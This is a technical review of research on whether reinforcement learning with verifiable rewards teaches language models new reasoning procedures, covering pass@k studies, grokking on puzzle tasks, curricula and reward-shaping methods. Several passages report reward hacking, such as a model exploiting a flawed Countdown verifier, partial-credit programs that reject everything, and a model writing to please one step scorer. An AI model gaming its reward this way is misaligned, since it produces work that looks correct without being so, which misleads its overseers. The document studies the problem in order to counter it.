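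Pang and Wang also used a simple classifier to predict the model's strategy from its internal state. Just before the original model began to reason, the classifier could predict better than chance whether the trace would use derivation or enumeration. For the co-trained model, it could do so only after the model had analysed the function. The original model may therefore commit to a strategy too early. But it had already read the whole problem by then, so the classifier might partly be detecting how hard the problem looked. The comparison controlled for the function and the test set, but outputs within one test set could still differ in length.

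All six Length Change functions also use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5. Pang and Wang don't mention such arithmetic when describing the training functions. The fall to 6 percent therefore reflects both a new relation between input and output and an unfamiliar calculation.

The results also come from one model, which Pang and Wang chose because it was neither too weak nor too strong for the task. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1 percent accuracy under the training conditions, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8 percent after 20 steps. Using a model of middling ability makes the failure easier to study, but leaves open whether a stronger model would also abandon derivation.

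The benefit of co-training may extend beyond these functions. On six mathematics tests, the co-trained model averaged 39.8 percent and the original 35.9. But several of those tests are small, and the largest difference, 10 points on the 2025 AIME, amounts to three questions.

### Comparing the tests

The table treats Pang and Wang's harder problems and strategy labels as separate tests, because they can mislead in different ways.

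| Test | What it varies | What a failure shows | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules | The meaning of symbols or actions, with the new meaning stated in the prompt | The model does not apply its skill under the new rule | It ignored the instruction but has the skill; the new rule also introduced unfamiliar numbers; the program could not read the answer |
| Solution check | How much of the response the program checks | A right answer came without a right solution | The program missed a valid solution; the reward gave no reason to report the solution carefully; the error was in a step that did not affect the result |
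| Renamed objects | Names in the problem, while the model's answer stays fixed | The answer works only for particular named objects | The task legitimately calls for names, or the names carry information |
| Harder problems | Length, number of solutions or type of function | The model's method, or its ability to carry it out, does not extend to these problems | The response ran out of tokens; the test also required an unfamiliar calculation |
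| Strategy labels | Nothing in the problem; a judge compares the methods in traces from easier and harder problems | The model used a different method on the harder problems | The judge made a mistake; a derivation that got stuck counted as enumeration |

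## Can reinforcement learning teach a procedure the starting model could not carry out?

A model that passes such tests may have learned its method during reinforcement learning, or it may have already had the method and only started using it more often. To find out which, researchers compare the trained model with the starting model, usually by giving both many attempts at each problem.

### The case that training adds no new abilities

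In the best-known comparison, from April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, before and after training with GRPO. They made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, with 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained counterpart.

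They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
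| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Up to step 150, single-attempt accuracy improved almost equally on training problems and new ones. After that, it rose another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones, so most of the later improvement was specific to the training problems.

Comparisons of individual problems support the same conclusion. A trained seven-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME at least once, and all 19 were among the 23 that its starting model solved. Among 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model also solved.

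Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's score in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read its traces for problems it rarely got right. They found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on the AIME, excluding an ambiguous case. Programming leaves less room for guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests, and the pass@k curves looked much the same as in mathematics.

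They concluded that current RLVR makes the starting model's existing reasoning paths easier to sample but adds no new ones, so the starting model's ability limits what the trained model can solve. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's traces did better than its own starting model at every number of attempts.

### Were the traces already there?

Part of the argument is based on *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token of a text. A low value means that the text is likely under the model. For each of two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues took 16 responses from a trained model and computed their perplexity under the starting model. The values were at the low end of the range for the starting model's own responses, which they took as evidence that the starting model would be likely to write such responses.

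But a few unlikely steps can barely change an average over tokens. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, and the starting model gives each of ten decisive tokens a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5. The perplexity rises by only about 4 percent, but the trace becomes about 10^17 times less likely. Meng and colleagues found that a few dozen tokens per response can account for most of the gain, so this is a realistic concern. The lists of solved problems are better evidence, though they cover few problems.

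The loss of coverage also takes time to appear. On MATH-500, the starting model in the table had a pass@256 of 96.2 percent. During training, the score rose to 97.2 percent by step 150 and had fallen to 95.4 percent by step 450. These differences are only a few problems, but they suggest that the length of training matters.

### Training on problems that are already within reach

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by that increase multiplied by

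k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 256, the multiplier is 256 when p is 0, but only about 4 × 10^−13 when p is 1/8. Raising the success rate on a problem that the model already solves in one attempt out of eight therefore barely increases pass@256. Chen and colleagues call further updates on such a problem *overtraining* with respect to that measure. They sampled eight rollouts per problem, and most updates came from problems with at least one success.

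They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. After the fifth epoch, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed around 72 percent. Between epochs 5 and 20, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench barely changed, from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, and coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

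The formula explains why these updates don't raise pass@256, but not why they lower it. If each prompt had its own table of logits, the average update would never lower the chance of success on the prompt it trains on, so pass@256 for that prompt shouldn't fall either. Much of the drop probably occurs because updates on one problem affect others through shared parameters, as in the interference that Nguyen and colleagues measured. That would also explain why pass@256 fell even on the training problems in Yue and colleagues' run.

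### Does one success in eight mean that a problem is solved?

Chen and colleagues treat a problem with one success in eight rollouts as if its probability of success, p, were 1/8, which would put its pass@256 within about 10^−15 of 1. But p could be much lower. A problem with p = 0.001 yields at least one success in eight attempts about 0.8 percent of the time, and its pass@256 is only about 23 percent, so updates on it could still raise pass@256 a lot.

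How often this happens depends on the training set. If nine tenths of the problems had p = 0.001 and the rest had p = 0.2, about 18 percent of the problems with exactly one success would be those with p = 0.001. If the two kinds were equally common, the figure would be about 2 percent. The assumption is reasonable for Chen and colleagues' training set, where the model soon succeeded on more than two thirds of its rollouts, but it could fail badly on a set chosen for its difficulty.

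The opposite error, assuming that the model cannot solve a problem when it can, is more common. If the model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, its pass@256 is almost 1, but a group of eight rollouts still has a 66 percent chance of containing no success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a problem with no success in a group may be one that the model already solves quite often.

The proposed method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, accounts for some of this uncertainty. It first assumes every value of p is equally likely, updates that assumption using the observed number of successes, and weights the problem by the average value of k(1 − p)^(k−1). The tested version uses k = 16. Problems with zero, one, two and three successes get weights of about 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the method still trains on problems with a few successes. Problems with four or more get no update.

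The gating method raised pass@1 on all four test sets, for example from 28.5 to 37.1 percent on OlympiadBench. Pass@256 stayed within half a point of the starting model on three sets and rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems. Standard policy-gradient training lowered pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 78.5 to 68.7 percent. The gating method therefore mostly kept what the starting model could already do and made it more reliable. Each result comes from a single training run.

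### Learning from failures alone

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both of the harder test sets they plotted. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, so Chen and colleagues gave each failed rollout a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. The update made those rollouts less likely, but there were no successful ones to reinforce.

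As in the earlier example with L, P and W, making failures less likely also raises the probability of correct solutions that the model hasn't found. This could plausibly help the model solve more problems in 256 attempts, but it only redistributes probability among traces the model could already produce. The experiment shows that some kinds of RLVR can improve coverage, but it doesn't show that the model acquired a new procedure.

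### Problems gained and lost

Chen and colleagues also tracked which problems the model could solve over the course of standard training. On three test sets, the starting model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. After training, it solved 38 of these at least once in 256 attempts, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved.

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a problem's success rate stays the same and only one of the 512 attempts succeeds, that success is equally likely to come before or after training. So if training has no effect, gains and losses with the same number of successes should be about equally common. Chen and colleagues count 32 lost problems that the starting model had solved at least five times, but only 3 gained problems that the trained model solved at least five times. The losses are therefore clearly real,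 but the gains are harder to establish.

A problem with a constant success rate of 1 percent has about a 0.9 percent chance of producing no successes in the first 256 attempts and at least five in the next 256, so a hundred such problems would produce about one apparent gain. One of the three gained problems had at least ten correct answers, which is hard to explain by luck. Standard training probably did enable the model to solve a few problems it could not solve before, but fewer than the raw count of 38.

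### A puzzle language with no early successes

The question is hard to settle with ordinary mathematics problems, because the starting model may have seen similar ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DELTA, a benchmark that includes a new programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots.

Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A program consists of linked nodes that can remove the first colour and branch on it, add a colour at the end, or send the robot to be accepted or rejected. In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The language has no variables, so the program has to record how much of the pattern it has matched by moving the robot to a different node. The prompt explains the whole language and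 gives a simple example.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 problems from the family and tested it on 100 others. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because every rollout failed.

They then rewarded each program by the share of test cases it passed. This partial credit rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and almost no programs passed every test. A program can earn partial credit without checking for the pattern. For example, one that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct.

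The partial credit was still useful as a warm-up. Sun and colleagues took the model trained with it and switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly until the model solved almost all the test problems. They call this *grokking*, a term for sudden generalisation after a long period with little visible progress.

The model may have been learning during the long plateau. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the curve would look flat, but the model would still get about 350 successes to learn from over 450 steps.

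A different 14-billion-parameter model made the same kind of jump on this family of problems, and the original model did so on two other kinds. In one of those runs, performance later collapsed as training continued.

A stored program for one pattern would usually fail on another, so the test results are good evidence of a procedure that works across the family. They don't show how well it works outside the family, because the training and test problems all came from within it.

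### How close was the starting model?

Zero successes don't prove that the starting model had no chance at all. After K independent failures, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, put the 95 percent upper limit on the success probability at

1 − 0.05^(1/K).

For K = 128, the limit is 2.3 percent, which is far from zero. But the model failed on a whole family of problems, and if it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems and all 12,800 failed, its average success rate was probably below 0.023 percent. At that rate, training would produce about one success every six steps. Since ordinary GRPO made no progress, the true rate was probably lower, or the successes were too scattered to help.

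A language model gives every possible trace some probability, so, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually form a correct answer given an astronomically large number of attempts. Saying that a starting model "already had" a procedure therefore means little without stating how many attempts it was allowed. On these puzzles, 128 attempts weren't enough for the starting model, while the trained model rarely needed more than one or two.

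The partial credit also gave the model information that a pass-or-fail reward would not have, because it favours rollouts that pass more tests even when all 16 fail. With ten test cases, the score could carry up to 3.5 bits, compared with at most one for pass or fail. Sun and colleagues wrote the tests, so they supplied some of what the model learned. But they didn't show it solutions to the puzzles, and the final jump happened when only complete solutions earned a reward.

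Partial credit isn't always enough. On a harder family of problems in the same language, the partial-credit score rose modestly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a complete solution. A graded reward helps only if programs that score slightly higher also tend to be closer to a working one.

### Transfer to harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

Sun and colleagues studied transfer with a different task. The model had to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside moving polygons and returns their positions at a given time. The starting model already solved some of the easiest problems, so training needed no warm-up and rewarded only complete solutions. Training used 1,000 problems from each of six families, all at the easiest level. After about 200 steps of very low success, accuracy on the training problems jumped to around 70 percent.

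The table gives the share of new problems that the trained model solved.

| Test problems | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Same level as in training | 70–85 |
| One level harder | 50–75 |
| Two levels harder | 15–50 |
| Three levels harder | Below 10 |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70 in the cases reported |
| Special periodic motion | Near 0 |

The most interesting result is that the model learned to combine features it had trained on only separately. For example, it trained on boxes that move and on scenes with gravity, but never on both together. It went from solving almost none of these combinations to solving most of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs make this easier, because the code for one feature can often be added to the code for another.

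In the special cases, the starting conditions were chosen so that the ball would repeat the same path. Sun and colleagues say the model failed because it had to discover a new mathematical regularity. But a correct general simulator would handle these cases without recognising that the motion repeats. The model may instead have failed because its simulators were only good enough for ordinary scenes, or because asking for the position at a series of times left more room for error.

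The decline on harder scenes also has at least two possible causes. The model may have written the wrong kind of program, or it may have written a mostly sound one whose small errors built up over more collisions. In Pang and Wang's experiment, the model often abandoned its method on harder problems. Success rates alone can't show whether that happened here.

### Composing functions the model already knows

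Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition more directly. They first made sure a model knew a set of functions that transform strings. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in its training.

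The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. The model probably learned a general habit of working out one result and using it in the next step. This counts as a procedure by the definition used here because it works on combinations outside the training set, although the model already knew each function.

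This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion if reinforcement learning cannot supply a missing basic skill but can teach the model to combine the skills it has in ways the starting model rarely does.

### Practice on easier or related problems

A model that can't solve the target problems might start by training on others. Sun and colleagues trained the model on the simplest Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, before moving to the pattern-finding puzzles. One intermediate family required programs that accept tapes matching a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns with repeated parts. The other required programs that read the colours as binary digits and compare the resulting number with a threshold.

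The model solved nearly all the target puzzles after practising on regular expressions, but few after practising on numbers. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make an intermediate problem useful. Matching a regular expression and finding a pattern both involve tracking how much of the tape fits so far, so a partial method for the first can carry over to the second.

Cai and colleagues used worked solutions to help a model solve harder mathematics problems. They gave the current model 256 attempts at each training problem and picked between 20 and 43 problems that it solved rarely or never. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's traces for those problems and ran GRPO on problems chosen to suit its current ability. They repeated this cycle three times.

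Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics test sets, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, counting each problem once per model. After training, 226 of these cases became solvable, while about 38 previously solvable cases no longer were.

It's hard to tell how much of this is new reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, started with a pass@1 of 15.2 percent on MATH-500 and solved 16.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts. Those scores are suspiciously low for such a model. If its responses were too long or the grading program couldn't read its answers, part of the gain may come from learning to finish responses and format answers.

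The published figures are also inconsistent in places. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main results list a pass@1 of 63.9 percent on MATH-500 after training, while the detailed results list 46.1 percent for pass@1 and 63.9 percent for pass@2.

The results also do not separate the effect of the teacher's traces from that of reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues compared their models with the starting models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with models trained only on the traces. There were few traces, but Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can raise pass@k at every k.

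The method may expand what a model can solve, but the evidence that repeated cycles keep expanding it is mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of training problems still unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 113 to 41 after the first cycle, then rose slightly to 43 and 45. For Qwen3-8B, the number fell in every cycle, from 88 to 48.

### What the successful cases have in common

In the clearest successes, DELTA's puzzles and the composition experiments, the model already had useful skills. In the composition experiments it knew the individual functions, and in DELTA it could read the description of the language and write programs with some correct behaviour. Where a necessary skill is missing, as may have happened with the harder Manufactoria family, there is little useful behaviour for rewards to reinforce.

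The models also had a way to reach their first successes. In the bouncing-ball task, the starting model already succeeded occasionally, while the Manufactoria puzzles required partial credit or practice on a related family of puzzles. Cai and colleagues used a teacher's traces for the same purpose, though it's less clear what their model learned.

In the successful runs, the training problems could also all be solved by the same method. A program that recognised one colour pattern was of little use for the next, but the model could construct each program in the same way. The verifier ran each program on several tests, which made accidental success less likely than when a model only has to give one number. In many mathematics experiments, by contrast, the problems call for many different methods, and a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning.

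Concentrated practice may be just as important. Sun and colleagues point out that a few very hard problems can get lost in a large, mixed training set. Their model trained on a single family of problems for about 450 steps before its success rate rose sharply. If those problems had made up 1 percent of a larger set, the model would have needed about 45,000 steps to train on them equally often. At the reported speed of about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 processors, that would take more than four months.

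## Which changes to training make a general procedure more likely?

Besides choosing which problems a model practises on, researchers have tried to influence what it learns by changing the update, the reward and the rollouts. Most of these studies measured how varied the model's solutions were, or how accurate it was on new problems of the kind it had trained on. Few tested whether the model's procedure still worked when the instance changed, which a general procedure also has to do.

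### Paying more for unlikely successes

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so faulty reasoning can't earn the reward by luck. They ran GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested the model on 200 others. The trained model proved more of these than the starting model when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer with the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512.

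To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the attempts at 800 training theorems by their probability under the starting model, then checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. Proofs that started out more probable gained probability more often, and the rarest correct proofs almost never gained any. The researchers call this *rank bias*. Similarly, in the earlier group of five L, one P and two W, P lost probability even though the model had sampled it.

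Their *unlikeliness reward* pays less for the proofs the model finds easiest to write:

reward = correct × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G),

where "correct" is 1 or 0, G is the group size, and the likeliest rollout has rank 0. The likeliest proof in a group earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely earns almost 1. A wrong proof earns 0 at any rank.

The effect on a single update is small. Suppose, in the group of five L, one P and two W, every L ranks above P and P ranks above both W. P's advantage rises from 0.58 to 0.79, and its probability after the update is 0.046 instead of 0.044, still below the initial 0.05. The formula also ranks traces rather than methods, so an unusual wording of a common proof gets the same bonus as a new idea.

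He and colleagues also tried taking a second gradient step on each batch. Likely proofs soon reach the clipping limit, so later steps act mostly on rarer ones. During a single pass through the training theorems, the starting model solved 7,707 of them without updates, and ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. With a stronger KL penalty added in each case, the second step raised the count to 8,008, the unlikeliness reward raised it to 8,023, and both together raised it to 8,065. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the starting model.

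In a larger run, the combined method raised the share of theorems solved within 128 attempts from 83.1 to 88.8 percent on problems like those in training. On miniF2F, a separate benchmark, the share rose only from 49.2 to 50.6 percent. Neither test used theorems altered in a controlled way.

In a toy simulation, a small network learned to choose among 128 actions, and the researchers made the task harder after training by raising the threshold for a correct action. Ordinary GRPO made success within 32 tries less likely on the harder versions, while the unlikeliness reward made it more likely on the hardest. But a network can do well on that measure just by spreading its choices across more actions, so the result is weak evidence about whether it learned a general procedure.

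### Giving hard problems more weight

Fan and colleagues adjust the weight of whole problems by multiplying the advantage of each correct rollout by the number of failures in its group. In a group of eight rollouts, the multiplier is 7 if only one succeeds and 1 if seven succeed. They use this in place of the ideal correction, which would divide each advantage by the probability of the solution to cancel the preference for common solutions. The probabilities of long traces vary so much that this division would make the updates unstable.

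The multiplier is never below 1, so easy problems lose weight only relative to hard ones. In the earlier group of six L and two W, an update with the same step size would lower P from 0.05 to 0.034, which is worse than the 0.039 under ordinary GRPO. The method could still protect P because its optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels changes in overall gradient size. If the whole update shrank by a factor of seven, P would fall only to 0.048.

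Their second method trains an extra network to predict what the model has been writing, then subtracts half of that network's logits from the model's own during sampling. This makes the model less likely to repeat familiar text and more likely to generate solutions it rarely produces, but generating rollouts takes about five times as long.

Fan and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. On the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reweighting averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across six benchmarks with one attempt per problem, compared with 69.7 percent for GRPO. With eight attempts, reweighting averaged 78.8 percent and GRPO 76.4 percent. In a separate test on the eight-billion-parameter model, reshaped sampling raised eight-attempt accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points on four benchmarks.

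Each result is the best of about 40 checkpoints, which inflates every method's score. The main comparison omits the starting models, so it doesn't show whether reweighting preserved solutions that ordinary training lost. It uses standard mathematics benchmarks, without controlled changes to the problems.

### Rehearsing solutions the model has already found

Extra weight does nothing for a solution that has stopped appearing in the rollouts. Averaging some layers of an early and a late checkpoint recovered a few such solutions in Zhou and Li's Countdown runs. d'Aliberti and colleagues try to prevent the loss. For each training problem, their method, Re:Max, stores the first verified example of every solution mode the model finds, up to 16. It then keeps training on these examples by adding a replay loss to the ordinary update:

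replay loss = −(1/n) Σ log π(e | x) / |e|,

where the sum covers the n stored examples e for prompt x, and |e| is the length of an example in tokens. Reducing the loss makes the stored examples more probable. Each has equal weight, however often the model found that solution and however long it is.

In a table of logits, the replay loss changes the logit of a stored class in proportion to 1/n − π, where n is the number of stored classes and π is the class's current probability. If L has probability 0.70, P has 0.05 and both are in storage, the loss raises P's logit in proportion to 0.45 and lowers L's in proportion to 0.20. The increase doesn't shrink as P becomes rarer, and the model doesn't have to sample P again to get it. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that a stored class can't vanish in this idealised setting, but the method can't supply a solution the model has never found.

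Re:Max builds on the MaxRL algorithm, and a variant, Re:Dr, builds on Dr. GRPO. On ModeBench problems that were not in the training set, Re:Max raised Qwen2.5-3B's average pass@8 by 0.154 and diversity by 0.088 compared with MaxRL. The controls below used Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and their results are averages over the five kinds of problem.

| Training | pass@8 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.444 | 0.004 |
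| No replay, 50 percent more training | 0.434 | 0.013 |
| No replay, groups of 24 instead of 16 | 0.435 | 0.008 |
| Replay of only the first solution found | 0.707 | 0.218 |
| Replay of every solution found (Re:Dr) | 0.796 | 0.372 |

Using more rollouts, through either longer training or larger groups, didn't help. Replaying one solution per problem produced about three quarters of the gain in pass@8, so most of that gain came from continuing to practise a known success rather than from keeping several solutions.

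Another control compared weighting stored solutions equally with weighting them by how often the model had found them. Equal weighting produced about 0.32 more distinct solutions per problem in eight attempts, but no detectable gain in accuracy. Pass@8 rose by 0.01, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to +0.14.

The runs without replay were also weak baselines. On the Python task, only 1.5 percent of rollout groups contained both successes and failures, so Dr. GRPO had almost no training signal. Tuning the learning rate or entropy bonus for accuracy improved the baselines on four of the five tasks, but replay still performed much better on the two tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues reported how it compared with the tuned baselines.

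Some of their tests changed the problem. In one, they withdrew an option, such as a colour in a graph problem, after the model had answered, and checked whether any of four correct answers remained valid. Re:Dr did better than its control by 19.7 percentage points on graphs and 9.6 on Countdown. Re:Max did better by 11.0 points on graphs but only 0.1 on Countdown. A model can do well on this test by giving varied answers, since it doesn't have to solve the changed problem.

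Another test kept the Python problems but removed an example program and some guidance from the prompt. The model trained with Dr. GRPO had solved 81 percent of the Level 2 problems and all the Level 3 problems within eight attempts, but it solved none without this help. The Re:Dr model's success rate fell from 89 to 56 percent on Level 2 and from 100 to 49 percent on Level 3. Replay made the skill less dependent on the prompt, though the test covered only 32 problems per level. On equation problems, the Re:Dr model solved 99 percent at Level 2, apparently its training level, but only 31 percent at Level 3.

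### Relying more on failures

If training narrows a model by reinforcing the successes it already produces most often, developers could reinforce successes less and suppress failures more. For a single prompt with its own logits, this makes no difference on average, and L still gains on P, because a reward of 0 for successes and −1 for failures is the usual reward minus a baseline of 1.

Individual groups do behave differently. Suppose L, P and W start at 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, and all eight rollouts fail. GRPO makes no update, but a reward of −1 for each failure raises L to 0.094 and P to 0.022. In the group of six L and two W, penalising only the failures lowers P from 0.05 to 0.046, whereas rewarding only the successes, without a baseline, lowers it to 0.043.

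In Chen and colleagues' experiment on groups with no successes, pass@256 rose above the starting model's, which supports the idea. Yao and colleagues also saw entropy recover when a model learned only from below-average rollouts. These results show better coverage of similar problems and more variety, but not success on changed instances.

Heavier penalties for failed rollouts have risks too. Fan and colleagues leave negative advantages unchanged because failed rollouts often contain sound steps, or fail only because they run out of tokens. Penalising failures also doesn't discourage a shortcut that the verifier accepts, because the shortcut counts as a success.

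### Scoring steps when every answer is wrong

Partial credit helped Sun and colleagues' model when every rollout failed. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gets a similar signal from a *process reward model*, a network trained to score individual reasoning steps. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model initially had no correct rollout on 46 percent of prompts from the MATH dataset, and one epoch of GRPO reduced that only to 40 percent.

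If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate makes the ordinary GRPO update. If all the answers are wrong, it adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantage for that step's tokens.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 percent for a seven-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative changes on six mathematics benchmarks. In percentage points, the average gains are about 3.0 and 1.6. The larger model's gain on the AIME, from 6.7 to 10 percent, comes from solving one more problem.

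Their own comparisons also show that relying on step scores alone can reduce accuracy. When these scores replaced the verifier entirely, the smaller model reached only 31.2 percent on GSM8K, against 71.1 percent with GRPO. Using them only when every answer was wrong brought accuracy back to 71.0 percent. The larger model lost little accuracy when step scores replaced the verifier.

On a set of especially hard prompts, the process reward model used in training gave the model trained only on step scores an average of 0.51, against 0.20 for VeriGate. An independent process reward model rated VeriGate higher, at 0.14 against 0.03, so the model trained only on step scores had apparently learned to write what one particular scorer rates highly. However, both models answered fewer than 2 percent of these prompts correctly.

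Adding up later scores may also favour long solutions. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the first step of a ten-step solution scoring 0.5 per step gets a total of 5, while the first step of a four-step solution scoring 0.9 per step gets 3.6. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same number to every total, or multiplying every total by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. Padding a solution with extra steps changes the totals unequally, so the proof doesn't cover it.

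VeriGate also doesn't penalise lucky guesses, because it ignores the step scores whenever at least one answer is right. Ding and colleagues' penalty for flawed positives addresses that problem more directly. The benchmark results show accuracy on mathematics problems, without controlled changes.

### Adding human demonstrations

Human solutions can show what an intended answer looks like, which a right-or-wrong reward can't. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish human outputs from the model's. The reward for a correct output is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it, and the reward for an incorrect output is 0.

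This reward can favour a correct method that the model rarely uses. Suppose people use L and P equally often, while the model's successes are 93 percent L and 7 percent P. An ideal discriminator that recognises the two methods would give L a score of about 0.35 and P about 0.88. In the group of five L, one P and two W, the update would raise the probability of P from 0.05 to 0.067. But if people rarely used P, the discriminator would discourage P however well it worked.

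Damani and colleagues tested the method on a Countdown task with a deliberately flawed verifier. True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent with little cheating, while the model trained with ordinary RLVR ended up exploiting the flaw. Demonstrations can therefore steer a model away from a shortcut that doesn't look like human work. They protect less against memorisation, because a memorised correct equation can look exactly like a person's answer.

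In a bug-fixing experiment, the method raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent on coding tasks absent from training. Ordinary RLVR was about as accurate but tended to rewrite whole programs, while the new method made small edits like those in the human fixes. Small edits are useful to programmers, but a model that can write a correct program from scratch may also have a good procedure. The discriminator saw only the finished code, so it couldn't favour sound reasoning directly. Training on its signal without the verifier didn't improve accuracy.

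### More problems, or more varied ones?

A larger training set makes it harder to succeed by storing answers, as the game experiments showed, but it doesn't prevent narrowing. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the model trained on each theorem only once, and its pass@512 still fell below the starting model's. D'Aliberti and colleagues used 384 problems of each kind and gave their model 128 attempts at each, so it had much more opportunity to memorise.

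The kind of variety in the training tasks also matters. Adding one-solution tasks helped Pang and Wang's model in a way that adding more functions of the original kind didn't. A stricter verifier can also make a shortcut useless, as Helff and colleagues' verifier did by renaming the trains. These two changes have some of the most direct evidence, because the researchers tested them on altered problems or names.

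A *generalisation bound* makes the value of more problems precise. Suppose a developer draws n training problems independently from one source, and training can end in at most 2^b policies, all specified before the draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then implies with at least 95 percent confidence that

average reward on new problems ≥ average reward on training problems − √((b ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)).

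With 10,000 problems and b = 1,000, the subtracted term is about 0.19, so a model that scores 0.90 in training would score at least 0.71 on new problems from the same source. With 100,000 problems, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 0.84.

The bound is useful only if the number of possible policies is small enough. In the earlier example with 10,000 problems, the rewards could provide 320,000 bits. If b were that large, the subtracted term would be 3.3, and because rewards can't be negative, the bound would guarantee nothing. The calculation couldn't rule out that the model had memorised its answers, but it wouldn't show that it had.

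Even a tight bound covers only the reward on problems from the same source as the training problems. A shortcut that works on all of these problems satisfies the bound as well as a sound method does. A guarantee for four-number Countdown puzzles also doesn't extend to five-number ones. For the guarantee to cover longer puzzles or new rules, the developer has to include them in the source, and then test the model on changes that the source still leaves out.
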